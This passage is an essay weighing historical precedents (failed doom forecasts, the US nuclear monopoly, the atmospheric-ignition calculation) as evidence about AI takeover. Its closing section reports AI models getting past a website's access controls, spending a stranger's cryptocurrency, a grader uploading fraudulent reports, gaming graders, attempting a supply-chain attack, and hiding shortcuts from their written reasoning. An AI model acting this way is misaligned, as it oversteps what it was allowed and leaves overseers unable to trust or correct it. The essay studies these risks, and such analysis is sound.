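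We can partly avoid this puzzle by looking at smaller disasters, since most people would survive to record them. No invention has killed a tenth of humanity within a few years of its introduction. If inventions had often come close to killing everyone, we would expect some to have killed many people, so this is evidence that earlier inventions were not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI too weak to take over might do nothing noticeable until it was strong enough. A takeover that left people alive would also have left witnesses, and history records no takeover by an invention, but no earlier invention could make plans.

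### Failed predictions of doom

Sceptics often use another class, earlier warnings that technology would bring disaster. Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings, documents alarm about electricity, bicycles, lifts and radio. The investor Marc Andreessen cited it in his essay *AI Will Save the World*, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng wondered whether today's statements about human extinction would one day appear on it.

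A website that collects foolish warnings has selection bias, like any hand-picked list. Its editors would have no reason to include the physiologist Yandell Henderson, who correctly warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Most of the alarms are also not very similar to fear of AI takeover. People who worried about bicycles, for example, mostly feared harm to health and morals, not the end of civilisation.

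The writer Ben Landau-Taylor uses cases much closer to AI takeover in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). He finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation, but a steady succession of such fears since. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that European civilisation would be wiped out in the next war, chiefly by aircraft. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. According to Landau-Taylor, people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse when it hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the argument for it.

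Baldwin's forecast is the best of these examples for a sceptic, because the war he feared took place and civilisation survived. The war killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s also had a fair test and failed. The predictions about fallout and nuclear winter have not been tested, because they describe what would follow a large nuclear war, and there has not been one. Landau-Taylor may be right that the models behind them were poor, but that does not show that the predictions failed.

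Even if we count all seven predictions on Landau-Taylor's list as failures, Freitas-Groff's formula gives 0.5/8, or about 6%. Few people would ignore a 6% chance that civilisation was about to end. A sceptic could lower the figure by adding electricity, lifts and a few hundred other scares, but those resemble takeover much less. taw's class has the same weakness, since it reaches a very low figure only by including many prophecies that have little to do with machines.

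Landau-Taylor does not claim that the pattern refutes the case for AI risk. He says we should judge each prediction's own reasoning on its technical merits, and that people's ability to destroy things has grown since 1918. He objects that writers on doom keep jumping from the claim that a disaster is possible in principle to the claim that it is coming soon. He is right to ask for the steps between these claims. But he also writes that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation, and gives little evidence for this beyond the failure of earlier predictions.

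Some predicted disasters may have been averted because people acted on the warnings. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving pollution, but he reports that most wealthy countries made companies install the necessary equipment during the 1970s. He also mentions that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They did so largely because two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a warning in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals. If we count that warning as a failed prediction of doom, we will wrongly treat it as evidence that warnings are useless.

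This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone who predicted a disaster that has not happened can claim to have prevented it. We can check such a claim by asking whether people did what the warning called for, and whether the danger then shrank as the theory implied. The ozone warning passes this test, since the layer began to recover after companies stopped making the chemicals. Baldwin's warning fails it. He thought complete disarmament required abolishing flying, but civilisation has survived without anyone abolishing it.

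One writer who worries about AI has proposed paying researchers up to $20,000 to build a dataset of such predictions. It would record whether the people building a technology were among those who feared it, and whether the warning could have survived serious criticism at the time. AI would differ from bicycles on both counts. For example, some of the people who fear AI most helped create it. The dataset should also record whether anyone acted on the warning.

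A reader of the proposal suggested that the panic over nanotechnology is the closest match to fear of AI. Around 2005, one campaign group expected the technology within ten years, warned of an arms race and wanted a single international body to control it. This clearly resembles current proposals about AI, so the failed prediction should count for more than any number of scares about bicycles. But it is only one case. Under Reichenbach's rule, the class must be narrow but still large enough to give reliable statistics, and no such class exists for AI takeover.

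## If superhuman AI arrives, what do the precedents say about takeover?

Even without a base rate for AI takeover, we can break the claim into parts. Takeover would require several separate things to be true, and a precedent can be good evidence about one of them and useless for the rest:

1. Superhuman AI is possible.
2. Somebody builds it within the period under discussion.
3. It has aims that conflict with people's.
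4. It can overcome people's resistance.

A forecaster can estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones are true, and then multiply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, the worried and unworried groups both gave AI about a 90% chance of surpassing people at most intellectual work by 2100. Suppose we treat this as the chance that the first two steps are true, and assume that AI would cause an existential catastrophe only if they were. We can then work out how likely each group must have thought a catastrophe would be once superhuman AI existed:

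- Worried group: 20% ÷ 0.9 = 22%.
- Unworried group: 0.12% ÷ 0.9 = 0.13%.

Proof that superhuman AI will arrive by 2100 should therefore raise the worried group's estimate of takeover from 20% to 22%, and the unworried group's from 0.12% to 0.13%. Even a perfect argument from failed dismissals could not raise these estimates further. It could have a much larger effect on someone who gives superhuman AI only a 5% chance of arriving, because becoming certain of its arrival would multiply that person's estimate of takeover by twenty.

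### Which steps do the precedents bear on?

This table shows where each precedent gives us evidence, for or against:

| Precedent | Possible? | Within the period? | Conflicting aims? | Able to overcome people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear energy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through the American monopoly |
| Go | Yes, for one game | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Fusion, flying cars, space settlements | No | Yes | No | No |
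| Nanotechnology | No | Yes | No | Yes, as a possible weapon |
| Self-driving cars | No | Yes | No | Slightly, because they need human help |
| Humans' effect on other animals | No | No | Partly | Yes |

Most of the precedents people cite are in the first two columns. Precedents matter least for the first step, because human brains are already evidence for it, much as birds were evidence that something heavier than air could fly. Even Brooks accepts that step. He quotes the futurist Roy Amara's saying that we overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, and he thinks people are probably underestimating AI's long-run effects. The failed promises he cites are mainly evidence about dates and costs, which belong to the second step.

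The column for conflicting aims is almost empty because aeroplanes and reactors have no aims. AlphaGo played to beat Lee Sedol, but only because its developers had trained it to.

### People wanted aeroplanes

The Wrights spent years trying to fly, and Szilard spent years looking for a chain reaction. Their success shows that determined people sometimes build what experts think impossible. Hardly anyone is trying to bring about an AI takeover, and most of the people building advanced AI want to prevent one. Anyone who argues that takeover may well happen because experts also doubted flight is ignoring that flight happened mainly because people worked to achieve it.

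People who worry about takeover can reply that developers do want the capabilities an AI would need to take control. Companies will pay for an AI that can work towards a goal for weeks, get round obstacles, find security holes and run a business with little supervision. On this view, ordinary commercial demand will bring about the fourth step, and only the AI's conflicting aims would be unintended.

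The reply seems right, but it changes the relevant precedents to inventions that had unwanted effects as well as wanted ones. Such inventions are common. The American engineer Thomas Midgley led the development of both leaded petrol and the first refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Nobody wanted the harm these products caused, and governments could withdraw both once they decided to act. Some of the companies that sold them resisted, but the chemicals could not act to prevent their own withdrawal. Midgley's inventions are therefore good evidence that developers can cause harm they did not intend, but not that they would be unable to undo it.

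People who expect an AI's aims to conflict with ours usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Freitas-Groff points out that this is also a claim about how other intelligent beings behave, so we can test it against history. The years after the Second World War provide one test.

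### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Some people wanted to exploit this monopoly, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. But the monopoly did not give the United States control of the world. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

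Scholars differ on why the monopoly achieved so little. The historian David Alan Rosenberg showed that the US arsenal was small, with nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled and ready to use. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, emphasises that Stalin took care not to look intimidated because he thought giving way to pressure would invite more of it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives more weight to moral restraint, since President Truman and many other Americans came to see the bomb as unlike other weapons.

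The implications for AI depend on which explanation is right. If the United States had too few bombs, the episode suggests that one powerful weapon is not enough to overcome a large country's resistance. That is somewhat reassuring about the fourth step, although an AI might be able to wait until it was stronger. Holloway's explanation is also somewhat reassuring, because an AI that still needed people's cooperation would have to make threats they believed. But if the Americans held back because of their values, the episode offers no reassurance about an AI with different values.

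The example of the United States gives mixed support to instrumental convergence. The country did not seize everything within its reach, but it did acquire allies and military bases around the world, as the theory predicts. A democracy is also a poor stand-in for a single agent, since its citizens disagree about what they want.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was much shorter than some in the country had hoped. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought it might last twenty years. If rivals caught up with the first superhuman AI as quickly, their systems might be able to restrain it, but that would help people only if those systems were on people's side.

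### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release heat, which could cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. No earlier explosion had set fire to the air, but that precedent was no use because none had been nearly as hot as an atomic bomb would be.

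The physicists answered the question by working out how the fire would have to spread. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's sums. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself set out a fuller argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy.
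2. To be on the safe side, assume that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough, and that each fusion releases as much energy as it possibly could.
3. Very hot air loses energy because electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of this radiation escapes.
4. Even on the pessimistic assumptions, the air always loses energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gains it.
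5. The margin is that narrow only at billions of degrees, and a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius would have to be that hot. Heating it would take millions of times more energy than the bomb released.

The scientists who tested the bomb had good reason to think it would not kill everyone, though people sometimes retell the story as if they did not know. The 1946 report still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and there were few experiments.

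Calculations of this kind can go wrong. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. An error that large would have exceeded a margin of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to the fifth step, where the bomb fell short by a factor of millions.

AI researchers have no equivalent calculation. They cannot work out from a training method which aims a system will end up with, or how large their margin of safety is. Sceptics who expect the fear of takeover to prove as unfounded as the fear of a burning atmosphere lack the kind of physics calculation that dispelled the earlier fear, and so do people who are sure that takeover will happen.

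### Turning each argument on its user

Many people who expect a takeover say that nobody will learn in time how to give superhuman AI aims compatible with people's, a problem known as alignment. This too is an expert claim that a technical goal is out of reach. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it in a 2023 BBC interview by comparing the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had built one, but engineers later made jet engines extremely reliable.

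This objection applies to Yudkowsky. He has written that alignment is possible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence within six months. So he thinks the solution is far off, but his own argument about Wilbur Wright implies that this impression is a poor guide to how long it will take.

His answer is that developers get no second chance at alignment. Engineers made jet engines safe by studying the ones that failed. Langley's full-sized machine fell into the river twice, and the Wrights crashed gliders and repaired them. If the first superhuman AI with harmful aims took control, nobody would be able to study the failure and try again. LeCun's defenders can reply that developers will practise on weaker systems, as the Wrights practised on gliders. The disagreement is then about whether lessons from an AI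 that could not take over will still apply to one that could. The history of flight cannot settle this, because an AI might behave well only because it is being tested, which a glider cannot do.

Failed promises are also a reason to doubt the promise that "we will keep control", which is about a technology that nobody has tested. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Within a year the project's two leaders had left and the company had dissolved the team. The deadline has not passed, but the promise already looks a lot like the promises about fusion. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the companies' plans for controlling superhuman AI to alchemy, a comparison Dreyfus once made about AI itself.

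Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program "in any version of the real world" could be clever enough to subvert human society yet fail to understand the problems it was causing for people. He also called it "a vain hope" to prove mathematically that an AI's goals match ours. Clarke's first law would count against both claims of impossibility. Brooks then reassured his readers that people have lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than we are and have desires of their own, without a single theorem about them. But humans, the more intelligent species, were in charge throughout that history, which is not encouraging if AI becomes more intelligent than we are.

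Russell is more consistent. He refuses to bet against human ingenuity when others call superhuman AI impossible, and he works on controlling such AI because he thinks ingenuity could succeed at that too. Anyone who trusts ingenuity to do one but not the other needs a reason based on how the two tasks differ. Yudkowsky's point about second chances is a reason of this kind, whether or not it is correct.

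### What AI systems did in 2026

People no longer have to argue about the last two steps from analogy alone, because they can watch what existing systems do. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published the results of setting three OpenAI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's builders had not planted any way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that they had spent five months designing and securing it with a security firm, and gives these results:

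| Model | Successful runs | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. To solve Zero Energy, a later simulated network, the two models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute's chief executive said he had expected Zero Energy to withstand attack for much longer.

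This is strong evidence about one ability an AI would need to overcome resistance. But people would fight back against a takeover, and no security team was watching this network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) emphasises. A setup error also gave the models a head start, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. The test provides no evidence about conflicting aims, because the models were doing what the testers had asked.

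OpenAI's published cases are evidence about AI models' aims. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of worrying behaviour in September 2026. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a government website blocked a model that was doing research. The model bypassed the controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model reasoned that a stranger's cryptocurrency was "effectively abandoned" and used it in June to pay for something it needed. OpenAI did not discover the payment until September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had notified over 100 organisations about such activity by 26 September.

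The hospital case poses a problem for Brooks's argument, which works only if a program that understood the harm it was doing would stop. The model's reasoning included several questions about whether its actions were ethical, but it took them anyway.

In both cases, though, the model was trying to finish a task that people had given it, and neither case shows an AI seeking power for its own sake. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a model which gets round its restrictions to complete a task already shows an early form of instrumental convergence. That seems fair, but getting past a website's controls is much less than resisting everyone who might switch the model off. There may also be a simpler explanation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that the models learned to cheat because automated graders failed to notice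 cheating and rewarded it. If so, better grading should help, and OpenAI has since improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and testing. But one of the 19 cases involved an automated grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own.

The 19 cases were also hand-picked by OpenAI, so we cannot calculate from them how often its agents misbehave. They do prove that such behaviour happens, and other evidence suggests that it is not confined to one company. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an incident in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. This is closer to takeover than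 either the network test or the hospital case, because a capable system attacked outsiders without permission, although people still found out and stopped it.

Google's evidence is more reassuring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, and says that people remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated.

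A model with harmless aims would pass Google's sabotage tests, but so might one that recognised them as tests, or one with harmful aims that saw nothing to gain from sabotage yet. How much we should learn from the result depends on how realistic the tests seemed to the model, which is hard to measure. The tests also covered only one model, which is not superhuman.

Google's own training also shows how such evidence could become less reliable. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa report that the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. OpenAI's reports quote its agents' written reasoning to explain what they did. If training teaches models to leave such behaviour out of their reasoning, developers will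 find fewer cases even if it is just as common.
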